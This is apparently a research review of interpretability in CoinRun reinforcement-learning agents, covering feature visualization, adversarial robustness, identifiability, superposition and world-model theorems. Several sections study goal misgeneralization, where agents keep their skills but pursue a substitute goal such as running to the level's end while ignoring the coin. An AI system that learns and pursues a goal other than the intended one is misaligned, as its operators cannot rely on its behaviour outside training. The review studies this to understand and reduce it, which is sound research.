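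The games should use each agent's training levels, because the 100-level agents already fail more than a third of new levels. Removing a real buzzsaw feature should mainly raise deaths from buzzsaws, while removing a landmark detector should cause failures of every kind, concentrated in the levels where that landmark appears.

The new study should also find features by attributing the policy as well as the value function. This takes some care. The network produces one number, called a logit, for each of the nine actions, and turns them into probabilities by

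$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Adding 5 to all nine logits changes none of the probabilities, so attributing a single logit could pick up features that have no effect on play. Three of the actions also do nothing, and how the agent divides its probability among them is meaningless. A better quantity to explain is the log-odds of pressing up, which prepares a jump:

$$F = \log \frac{p_{\text{up}} + p_{\text{up-left}} + p_{\text{up-right}}}{\text{sum of the other six probabilities}}$$

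Integrated gradients can divide this among the activations of layer 2b, just as they divide the value. If the ratings are flat below 1,000 levels because the value function tends to memorize, features found this way should become interpretable with fewer levels.

All the agents should also be given the same recorded screens, at least for part of the test, because differences between two agents' features can come from the screens each agent visits. Garcin and colleagues found that giving the value function its own network changed which screens an agent visited, and that the policy network's features then carried 37% more information about the value. The increase came from the screens containing more of that information, not from the policy network extracting it better.

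### Training new agents

Fourteen agents are enough to confirm a large effect but not to study the range from 100 to 1,000 levels. The two agents at each size allow a rough estimate of how much an agent's average rating varies by chance, and the standard deviation comes out at about 7 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

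$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

agents, where $s$ is that standard deviation. For a difference of 10 points, this gives eight agents per group. For 5 points it gives more than 30.

Cobbe and colleagues released code that can draw a different set of levels for each agent, so the agents in a group need not share the quirks of one set. But the code is old, and its instructions specify TensorFlow 1.12 and Python 3.6.

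Training new agents with a second network design would also make it possible to separate the effect of the number of levels from the effect of generalization. Nature-CNN generalizes worse than IMPALA from the same levels. If interpretability depends on generalization, Nature-CNN should need more levels before its features become interpretable. If it depends directly on the variety of the levels, both networks should improve at about the same number of levels. The two designs differ in other ways that affect interpretability, so the point at which each network's ratings start to rise matters more than how high they get.

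## Why did more varied graphics not help?

When Hilton's team applied a technique called feature visualization to an agent trained on CoinRun, it produced only clouds of colour. CoinRun builds its levels from a small stock of sprites, so the team tried training another agent on a version whose sprites were generated by a randomized program. This made no noticeable difference to the visualizations. The team thinks this is because an agent can play CoinRun by recognising a few small arrangements of pixels, even when the sprites vary, so the added variety created little need for better vision.

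### Drawing what excites a neuron

Gradient-based feature visualization creates an artificial picture that excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the usual procedure, which starts from random noise and adjusts the picture step by step. If $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation for picture $x$, each step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

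where $\eta$ is a small step size. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but it changes the weights and leaves the pictures alone.

Hilton's team compared their agent with GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The method worked well for GoogLeNet, but for the CoinRun agent it gave comparable pictures only in the first layer, which is a much easier case. Before its ReLU, a first-layer detector computes $w \cdot x + b$, so the gradient is $w$ for every picture, and the procedure draws the detector's weights. A gradient for layer 2b passes back through layers 2a and 1a and changes with the picture.

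### What the team tried

| Change | Purpose |
|---|---|
| More jitter, or less | Shifting the picture at random between steps favours patterns that work in several positions |
| Penalty on first-layer activations | Discourages extreme colours such as pure red or black |
| "Caricature" objective | Exaggerates the network's response to a real screen instead of exciting one neuron |
| NMF directions | Excites a direction that NMF found instead of a single channel |
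| Procedurally generated sprites | Broadens the range of pictures in training |
| Noise, per pixel or in correlated patches | Also broadens the range of pictures |
| Adversarial training | Trains the network on inputs altered to mislead it |

The penalty shrank the area of extreme colour but did nothing else useful. None of the other changes noticeably improved the pictures. The team tried adversarial training only briefly, so its failure is weak evidence against it.

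The sprite trial was also an indirect test of the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that varied sprites should make features for colour patterns easier to interpret, mainly in the layers before 2b. The team reported what happened to the visualizations, but a feature can be interpretable even if this method fails to visualize it, as with the coin and buzzsaw features in layer 2b. A direct test would collect patches of real screens for layers 1a and 2a, with and without varied sprites, and have people rate them.

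### Why shortcuts produce clouds of colour

A simple pixel cue works on the training screens, but feature visualization searches through all possible pictures. A CoinRun input has 12,288 numbers, and nearly all combinations of them look nothing like the game.

Take an invented detector for pictures with three pixels:

$$a = 2x_1 + x_2 + 5x_3$$

Suppose the third pixel is black, with the value 0, in every training picture. Its weight of 5 then has no effect on the detector's output, and gradient training leaves the weight at its random starting value because its gradient is proportional to $x_3$. But feature visualization changes the pixels in the ratio 2 : 1 : 5, so the third pixel dominates the resulting picture even though it plays no part in the game.

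Noise should help in this example, because once the third pixel varies at random, its large weight makes the output erratic, and training should shrink it. But noise didn't help in CoinRun. Noise and new sprites can remove some accidental weights without forcing the network to recognise whole objects, as long as some small cue still distinguishes a buzzsaw from a box.

### Do the refinements rescue the hypothesis?

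The team tentatively concluded that too little variety in colours and textures may make features hard to interpret at every level of abstraction, possibly because gradients from higher layers pass back through the lower ones. They also suggested that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires.

Taken literally, the first lesson conflicts with the interpretable object features the team found in layer 2b despite CoinRun's uniform graphics. It makes more sense as a claim about gradient-based visualization. The methods that worked in layer 2b don't need gradients through the layers below it. Dataset examples only run real screens forwards through the network, and attribution to the value function uses only the layers above 2b. On this reading, the failed visualizations are weak evidence about whether the features are interpretable.

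The second lesson could make the hypothesis even harder to refute, because a defender can now also blame unreadable features on a task that did not require the variety. To rule out that explanation, researchers would have to measure how visually demanding the task is before looking at the agent. For example, they could find the smallest patch of screen from which a separate classifier can identify 99% of objects. If three-by-three patches are enough both before and after the sprites change, the new sprites have made the game more varied but not visually harder.

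The refined hypothesis makes a prediction that the original does not. Imagine two games with the same sprites, which vary independently in colour and shape. Objects in warm colours kill the character in one game, and round objects do in the other. The original hypothesis gives no reason to expect more readable features in one game than in the other, since the pictures are equally varied and each game has a relevant property to detect. The refined version predicts recognisable shapes only in the second game, because a few pixels are enough to distinguish warm colours from cool ones. If both games produced the same clouds, that would count against the refined version.

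### Robot arms with randomized surroundings

The closest existing experiment gives the refined version of the hypothesis some support. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to reach a red ball. The colours and textures of everything except the ball changed at every timestep for half the agents and stayed fixed for the rest.

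Feature visualization worked better for the agents with changing surroundings. Their first-layer detectors looked more like edge detectors, and many in the second layer resembled the red ball with a blue-green surround. The agents trained with fixed graphics had simpler, more colourful detectors. In a separate measurement across 40 agents, the detectors of those trained with changing graphics also had more spatial structure.

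Here, random graphics probably made the task visually harder. An agent can find the ball by looking for red if nothing else in the scene is red, but it needs a better cue if the table or floor may also turn red. The researchers tested this by adding a red cube to the scene. Among agents that controlled an arm called Fetch and received data from its joints, those trained with random graphics reached the ball in 96% of trials, compared with 24% for those trained with fixed graphics.

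With fixed graphics, agents controlling a second arm, Jaco, developed more structured detectors than Fetch agents. Jaco had to reach a ball anywhere in a three-dimensional space, while Fetch's ball always lay on a table. The result is what one would expect if readable features depend on the visual demands of the task, though the arms also differed in appearance and in how the agents controlled them.

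Random graphics did not make the whole network readable, and pictures that maximized the value function or the policy outputs remained largely uninterpretable. The networks had only two convolutional layers, so the improvement came in layers shallower than CoinRun's 2b. The pictures also did not reliably show how much a detector mattered. One first-layer detector in a Jaco agent produced an almost black image, yet removing it cut the success rate from 81% to 72%.

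### Earlier attempts on Atari agents

Hilton's team knew that others had struggled with Atari games. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) tried blurring, jitter, rotation, scaling and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, but the resulting images still looked nothing like the games. Their explanation, similar to the one for CoinRun, was that the agents' features are "not complex enough" to reconstruct a meaningful screen.

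They therefore restricted the search to plausible screens by training a second network, a generator, on 10,000 frames from the game. The generator turned a list of 100 numbers into a screen, and they adjusted those numbers instead of the pixels. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, they looked for screens on which the agent most valued each action. The search produced screens with little oxygen left for every action, although the only sensible move on such screens is to surface. This suggested that the agent had not learned that low oxygen is dangerous, and recorded games confirmed that it mostly died by suffocation.

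The generator makes the pictures realistic, though, so a clear picture of a submarine does not prove that the agent recognises the whole shape. The generator can also lose information the agent needs. When the agent played *Q\*bert* from the generator's reconstructions instead of the real screens, its average score fell from 64 to 31, while in *Pong* it stayed at 14. A generator for CoinRun would still help to test the first refinement. If it produced clear, consistent pictures for layer 2b, the problem would be the search through unrealistic images.

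*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) reports more success without a generator. It compares DQN, a method that learns the value of each action, with Rainbow, an improved version. For a Rainbow agent playing *Seaquest*, an image that maximized one output seemed to show the submarine's location and the seabed, but nothing similar was seen for DQN's outputs. In *Freeway*, one of three Rainbow neurons appeared to capture the lanes of the road.

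Both agents played the same games, so the variety of the graphics cannot explain the difference. The cause may be the training method or the kind of output, since Rainbow predicts a range of possible rewards instead of one average. There are only a few examples, and Such and colleagues tuned some of the visualization settings by hand.

### Are these the same as non-robust features?

The CoinRun agent's pixel shortcuts resemble what Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call non-robust features. These are patterns that help a network classify pictures but that a tiny change can reverse. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if

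$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this stays true under the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\, y f(x + \delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second. Suppose 1,000 pixels are each brighter by 0.01 in one class and darker by 0.01 in the other, on a scale where full brightness is 1. These differences add up to +10 in one class and −10 in the other, a clear signal. Darkening each pixel by 0.02 would turn +10 into −10, but a person would hardly notice the change.

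To show that networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered training photographs slightly so that an existing network misclassified them, then relabelled them with that network's wrong answers. A picture that looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were chosen at random, and still got 43.7% right even when each class always received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. The slight alterations must have contained information that helps classify new photographs.

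Non-robust features are only partly comparable to what Hilton's team called "non-diverse features". They work well on new photographs, but a landmark memorized from one of 100 CoinRun levels is useless on new levels. The colour patterns in the lower layers of the main CoinRun agent are more like non-robust features, because they also help on unseen levels. The term "non-diverse features" therefore covers both features that fail to generalize and features that generalize within the game but depend on fragile cues.

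Non-robust features also weaken the link between generalization and interpretability, because a network may generalize well to new pictures using patterns that people cannot see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) is less pessimistic, arguing that many of these patterns are entangled with meaningful ones and may be more interpretable than adversarial alterations make them look.

More recent work shows that fragile features do not explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish alterations that use patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network. They told the two apart by testing whether an altered picture also changed the answers of four other networks trained the same way from different random starting weights.

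The same test could show where CoinRun's clouds of colour come from. Researchers could create an image that maximizes one agent's value function and show it to other agents trained on equally many levels. If their value functions are also high for that image, it probably contains a cue that agents generally learn from CoinRun. If not, the image is more likely to reflect accidental weights, like the 5 in the three-pixel example.

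### Does robust training make features easier to visualize?

For photographs, it does. Adversarial training looks for the small change to each picture that hurts the network most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed picture:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{Loss}_\theta(x + \delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained networks of the same design on ImageNet photographs with and without this step. They visualized features in the last layer before the output, using no jitter, blurring or other aids. The standard network gave mostly meaningless patterns, while the robust network gave recognizable ones. In the robust network, visualizing a feature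 from different starting images produced the same concept, which also appeared in the real photographs that activated the feature most.

Standard networks are therefore harder to visualize than the comparison with GoogLeNet might suggest. Jitter and similar aids improve the pictures, but Engstrom and colleagues point out that they also make it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network and how much from the aid.

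Both networks learned from the same photographs, so a larger collection of images cannot explain the improvement. Counting the altered pictures as extra diversity would make "diversity" include changes that people can barely see. Robust networks also tend to be slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures, which is the usual measure of generalization, yet their features are easier to visualize. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that generalization makes features interpretable. Defending that claim would require measuring generalization on altered pictures too.

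Changing the training pictures does not seem to work as well as changing the training procedure. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from photographs, and ordinary training on the results gave networks some resistance to attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network classified only 2.0% of attacked pictures correctly, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the cleaned photographs still contained non-robust features. New sprites may likewise have left many of CoinRun's shortcuts in place.

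Adversarial training might still fail in CoinRun even with a longer trial. It discourages a network from using cues that a small change can reverse, but a large patch of yellow is a robust cue for a coin if nothing else in the game is yellow. A network that relied on yellow could resist attack and still produce a yellow cloud. If the refined hypothesis is right, adversarial training should help more in a game where objects differ only in shape.

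Even a clear visualization may be less informative than it seems. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports two large experiments in which feature visualizations gave people no more information than simple baselines. Any new trial in CoinRun should therefore test whether the pictures help people predict which game screens will activate a feature.

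## What does an agent learn about things that always appear together?

If two things always appear together in training, an agent cannot learn which of them matters, however many levels it plays. In CoinRun, the coin is always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that runs to the wall earns as much reward as one that runs to the coin. Training on 100,000 levels largely prevents overfitting to particular levels, but it does not resolve this ambiguity. The number of levels may therefore matter less to the diversity hypothesis than whether the things in them vary independently.

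### Attributions with the wrong sign

Hilton's team noticed that some of their attributions had unexpected signs. On one screen, for example, the buzzsaw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution at the position next to it. The team's best guess was that this came from collinearity, which means that inputs rise and fall together. Neighbouring pixels do this, and so do coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level.

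They illustrated the idea with a toy example. Suppose the value function ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. Let $c$ be 1 when a coin is on the screen and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ do the same for a long wall. If the network simply adds up the two signals, the rise is

$$\Delta V = a\,c + b\,w$$

In training, $c$ and $w$ are always equal, so the network only needs $a + b = 2$. It could give the coin and the wall 1 point each, or give the coin 3 points and the wall −1. With the second split, the wall appears to be bad for the agent, even though it means the agent has nearly finished.

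More training on the same kind of level does not fix this. Because $c = w$, each gradient update changes $a$ and $b$ by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. A network that starts at $(0, 0)$ ends at $(1, 1)$, and one that starts at $(2.5, -1.5)$ ends at $(3, -1)$. The random starting weights therefore determine the sign of the wall's attribution.

On a level with a long wall and no coin, the first network raises the value by 1 point when the wall comes into view, and the second lowers it by 1. If the wall stands in the middle of the level, where the value should not change, both networks are wrong, and only the weights $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ fit both this level and the ordinary ones. Another 100,000 ordinary levels would not determine the weights, because each would give the same equation, $a + b = 2$.

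This could also have lowered the interpretability ratings, since a feature with an arbitrary sign would be rated lower even in an agent that completes every new CoinRun level. It may be one reason the average stopped rising at about 84%, though nobody has checked.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what agents do when the coin is no longer next to the wall. They trained agents for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun, with the coin always next to the wall. In the test levels, they put the coin at a random place within the agent's reach.

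The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. An agent that has memorized a few levels fails differently on new ones because it also lacks the skills to play them.

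The team then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and larger percentages helped more. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's earlier post about the same experiment read the graph as showing a threefold drop at 2%. All these agents trained on equally varied layouts, so the improvement came from breaking the link between the coin and the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this "diversity of a different sort".

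The commenter also pointed out that agents died or got stuck more often as the coin's position varied more, and guessed that some had learned that running right was not enough but had not mastered what to do instead. Agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end did not ignore it completely, since they missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it would.

An agent may still rely on a correlation that training breaks only slightly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at varying positions within a region around the corner. Agents trained on larger regions did better in fully random mazes, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

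### Detecting a coin without seeking it

The coin feature in layer 2b does not show that Hilton's agent was pursuing coins, because a coin detector is useful in CoinRun even to an agent that never steers by it. The value function can use a coin on the screen to predict that the level will end very soon. The policy doesn't need that information, since going right is a good choice whether or not a coin is in view.

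jbkjr and Langosco repeated the original attribution analysis on that agent with the coin moved. The coin generally no longer had positive attribution. When they extracted a new set of features from the modified game, several responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none clearly picked out the coin by itself.

One possible explanation is that the network had learned to respond to a coin beside a wall. Compare two ways of computing the 2-point rise:

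$$\Delta V = c + w \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta V = 2\,c\,w$$

At the end of an ordinary level, both formulas give 2, and integrated gradients attribute 1 point to the coin and 1 to the wall under each. For a coin on its own, the first formula gives a rise of 1 and the second gives no rise. Attributions from ordinary levels therefore cannot show which formula the network uses, but the results with the moved coin look more like the second.

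In a comment on the post, Hilton had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the analysis. The modified game lacked the painted velocity squares that the agent had trained with, so more had changed than the coin's position. The new features also came from the modified game, so the old coin direction might have dropped off the list even if it still had some attribution. A loss of attribution could also mean that the lower layers responded less to a coin in an unusual place or that the upper layers gave the response less weight, and Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of the two.

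Langosco and colleagues took a simpler measurement on their own agent, recording the value function's output for 950 screens from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The value function and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the agent could pass through the end wall. In a typical game, the value function peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so a policy with the same goal would have stopped there. In all 114 games in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

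A correct account of the value function may therefore predict the agent's behavior poorly. Hilton's team did not run their removal test on the coin direction, so it is unclear how much the policy relied on that direction. If the policy mainly moves the agent right, removing the coin direction should barely affect how many ordinary levels the agent completes.

The coin feature is an awkward case for the diversity hypothesis because it shows that a label that fits a feature on the training distribution may not hold outside it. The feature counts as interpretable in every level CoinRun can generate, but it leads people to a wrong prediction when the coin is moved.

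### How common do separating levels have to be?

In the toy example one separating level was enough, but only because the network had to fit every level exactly. In real training small errors can remain, so the frequency of such levels matters. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured this in three maze games, using a program that generated new levels throughout training. They varied the share of levels that separated the true goal from a substitute the agent could learn instead, from 0.001% to 10%, and then tested the agents on separating levels.

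| Game | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share needed to prevent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents did well on ordinary levels but pursued the substitute on levels that separated it from the goal. The 2% share that helped so much in CoinRun would have been too small in two of the three games. Much longer training helped slightly in Cheese on a Dish.

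Rare levels have little influence on training because they barely change the average score. Suppose the score on each level lies between 0 and 1, and an agent pursues the substitute everywhere. It loses at most 1 point on each separating level and nothing on the others. If 1% of levels are separating, its average score is at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that ends within 0.01 of the best score can produce this agent. For comparison, Hilton's main agent still failed about 0.5% of its levels at the end of training.

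Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, but their proof shows only that such an agent is possible. Which goal an agent learns depends on the network and the training method.

They also tried choosing training levels by regret, which is the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best score anyone could get there:

$$\text{regret} = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \text{level}) - V(\pi, \text{level})$$

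An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so this method selects those levels more often. If training brings the agent's worst-case regret within a small margin of the minimum, the agent's score will be within that margin of the best possible score on any mixture of the available levels.

In practice the method prevented failures at much smaller shares. In Cheese in the Corner, every version worked at 1%. The most advanced version succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried when it could calculate the best possible score exactly. When it had to estimate that score in Keys and Chests, it did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs separating levels, so it could not have helped with the original CoinRun generator, which never moves the coin.

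These results make a count of levels look even less adequate as a measure of diversity. All the mixtures with a share above zero contain the same kinds of level in different proportions, yet agents learn different goals from them. Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by training two sets of CoinRun agents on equal numbers of levels, with the coin always at the end for the first set and moved in 10% of levels for the second. If independence is what matters, the second set should have separate features for coins and walls, with signs that make sense.

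### Which of two joined properties does an agent choose?

A single object can also combine properties that always appear together in training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, in mazes that changed with every game. An agent trained to reach a red cross could succeed by looking for red things, for crosses, or for red crosses. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 goals, made from four shapes and three colours. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, each on a different goal, for 108 agents in all.

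Brown and Young put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which object it reached first, with 100 games for each of 276 pairs. Some pairs included colours and shapes that the agents had never seen. Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose, but their choices were fairly consistent. They fitted a score to each object, like a chess rating, and the scores predicted the more popular object in 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting.

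Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar test. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The games and training set-ups differed, so there may be no general rule about which property an agent will prefer.

An agent's history also influenced the choice. When the second goal shared a property with the first, agents valued the shared property more and the new one much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two goals could considerably change an agent's final preferences.

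The coin-and-wall equation behaves similarly. Suppose an agent first trains on red crosses and learns to give the cross shape the full 2 points. If it then trains on black crosses, the shape alone already gives the right answer, so no error remains and the agent learns nothing about black. The starting weights again decide the split, but here they come from the first stage of training instead of being random as in the earlier example.

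Brown and Young's model is more elaborate, but it likewise tracks a few numbers through training and predicts the agents' choices well. So the outcome of training on properties that always appear together can be predictable, even though the training levels don't determine it.

### When does training recover the true variables?

Theorists call the general version of this problem identifiability. They assume that a few true variables, such as positions and speeds, produce everything the network observes. A variable is identifiable if any network that performs perfectly in training must have recovered it, at least up to some simple transformation. In the coin-and-wall example, $a$ and $b$ are not identifiable until training includes a level that separates the coin from the wall.

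Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a result for agents that learn without any reward from the game. Their theorem concerns a method called Contrastive Successor Features. The method gives the agent a random direction $z$, called a skill, and rewards it for changing its own features in that direction:

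$$r = \left(\phi(o') - \phi(o)\right) \cdot z$$

Here $\phi(o)$ and $\phi(o')$ are the network's features before and after a step. At the same time, the network learns features from which one can tell which skill the agent was using. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The skills point in enough different directions to cover the whole space of true variables.
- Under each skill, the true variables tend to change in that skill's direction, and over all skills together the changes are spread evenly.
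- Each change reveals which skill produced it.
- No two states of the world look identical to the network.
- The network compares feature changes with skills by a dot product, and training finds the best possible solution.

The conclusion is that $\phi(o) = A s$, where $s$ is the list of true variables and $A$ is a fixed matrix. So each feature is a weighted sum of the true variables, with the same weights in every situation.

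The first assumption serves the same purpose as the level with a wall and no coin. If the skills leave out some direction, the agent never sees how the variables change along it, so training cannot identify them. Random behaviour does not count as diversity here, because an agent that picks all its actions with equal probability behaves the same under every skill, and nobody could infer the skill from its actions.

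Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated robots, whose true variables they knew, by checking how well a weighted sum of the network's features could reproduce those variables. The fit was good when the network received the robot's state directly. When the network saw a four-legged robot through camera images, the features still fitted well, but changes in the features fitted only moderately. When they trained a simulated ant with a small fixed set of skills, it explored less and its features fitted less well.

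This is the closest theoretical support for the idea that diversity produces features corresponding to real things. But the diversity is in the agent's behaviour, whereas CoinRun varies its levels, and the training method is very different from PPO. It is also unclear how widely the assumptions hold outside the few simulations studied.

Even a perfect result of this kind would leave an interpretability researcher with work to do. Suppose the true variables are the distance to the coin, $d$, and the agent's height, $h$, and the network has learned

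$$\phi_1 = d + h, \qquad \phi_2 = d - h$$

These features satisfy the theorem, since one can recover $d$ as half of $\phi_1 + \phi_2$. But the screens with the highest $\phi_1$ would show an agent that is high up, far from the coin, or both, and a person looking at them would have trouble naming the feature.

This network has a readable direction, because $\phi_1 + \phi_2$ tracks distance alone. The theorem guarantees such a direction for each true variable but does not identify it. Reizinger and colleagues could find it because they knew the true variables from the simulator. Someone examining an unfamiliar network would have to search among infinitely many mixtures. The useful directions in Hilton's agent were much easier to find because they were nearly single channels, which the theorem gives no reason to expect. The true variables may also mean little to a person if they are, say, the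 angles of a robot's joints.

### What must a capable agent know about its world?

Other theorems start from what an agent can do. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a large range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, which describes what affects what and how strongly.

The proof shows how to infer the model from the agent's decisions. In a simplified example, option A gives a reward of 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise, while option B always gives 0.3. An experimenter blocks the event in some share of cases and tells the agent what that share is. If the agent switches from A to B when the experimenter blocks half the cases, then A must be worth 0.3 at that point, so the event must happen 60% of the time when nobody blocks it. By observing many such switches under different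 changes, the experimenter can work out the whole model, including which variables cause which.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and still decides well after changes to any relevant variable, including mixtures of these changes. It also assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. Under these assumptions, for almost all environments, the exact causal model of everything that affects the agent's success can be worked out from perfect decisions. Slightly imperfect decisions give an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the imperfection.

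The theorem applies to changes like moving the coin while leaving the wall in place. An agent that handled all such changes must have learned that the coin produces the reward and the wall does not. The agents trained with the coin always at the end failed this test, so the theorem does not show that they learned this. CoinRun is also outside the theorem's formal scope, which is limited to decisions that do not influence the payoff by changing the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to decisions that do.

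In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) do allow actions to change the environment. They show that if an agent can pursue many different goals, each made up of a series of steps, its choices reveal the probability that any action in any state leads to any other state.

The method makes the agent bet on its own results. Suppose a jump clears a gap with some unknown probability. We have the agent make 100 jumps and offer it two goals: clear the gap at most $k$ times, or clear it more than $k$ times. The agent commits to one with its first move. If it switches from the second goal to the first when $k$ reaches about 70, the jump must succeed about 70% of the time. An agent without this information would often choose the wrong goal.

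If the agent can handle goals of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible, the error in an estimated probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and a perfect agent, this is 0.1 when $n = 51$ and 0.01 when $n = 5{,}001$. An agent can be perfect at goals that involve only the next step without having learned any of these probabilities.

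The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment and never acts at random, but neither is true in CoinRun. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, although agents that act at random give less precise estimates and $\delta$ must be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original result required.

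These results are hard to apply to CoinRun mainly because its agents have only one goal. They can't be given a different one, such as clearing a gap at most 70 times. An agent that always heads right and dodges obstacles could score very well in the ordinary game while knowing little else, so its success does not imply that it has a general model of the game.

### Why a world model need not have readable parts

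The theorems about capable agents concern information that someone could extract from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that their method uses only the agent's policy, not its activations. They see this as an advantage because the method applies to agents of any design. They also say their result proves that the policy contains a world model, but does not show whether the agent uses it, for example to plan.

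This independence from design is a drawback for testing the diversity hypothesis. Two networks could always choose the same actions even if one had a separate direction for each kind of object and the other spread every object over tangled combinations of hundreds of units. The extraction method would give the same world model for both, so a researcher could not use it to tell which network had readable features. A large enough lookup table that listed the right action for every situation and goal would also contain a world model in this sense, even though it would have no features.

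## Does superposition explain why memorizing agents look uninterpretable?

Superposition may partly explain why memorizing agents look uninterpretable. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap. In a toy model of superposition, a network trained on few examples stores the examples themselves instead of the features they share. Its weights look jumbled to anyone searching for those features, but they are orderly when sorted by training example.

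The agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels may be orderly in the same way. But the toy model is far simpler than the agent. If the best known rule for when general features appear in the toy model also applied to CoinRun, they would appear at about ten training levels instead of thousands.

### Fitting five features into two dimensions

A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles. If a network represents two features along them, it can read either one without picking up the other. A third feature has to overlap with at least one of the first two, so reading it also picks up some of whatever it overlaps with. Researchers call this interference.

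Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs. Suppose a single unit has to represent both buzzsaws, $f_1$, and coins, $f_2$. The network can use positive numbers for buzzsaws and negative numbers for coins:

$$h = f_1 - f_2, \qquad f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$$

This works perfectly unless both features appear at once, in which case they cancel. The ReLU is essential. According to a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, no purely linear readout can recover more than half the variance of each of two sparse features stored in one dimension.

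Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their model compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to reconstruct $x$:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features and two dimensions. The model represented only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but it represented all five when they were usually absent, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

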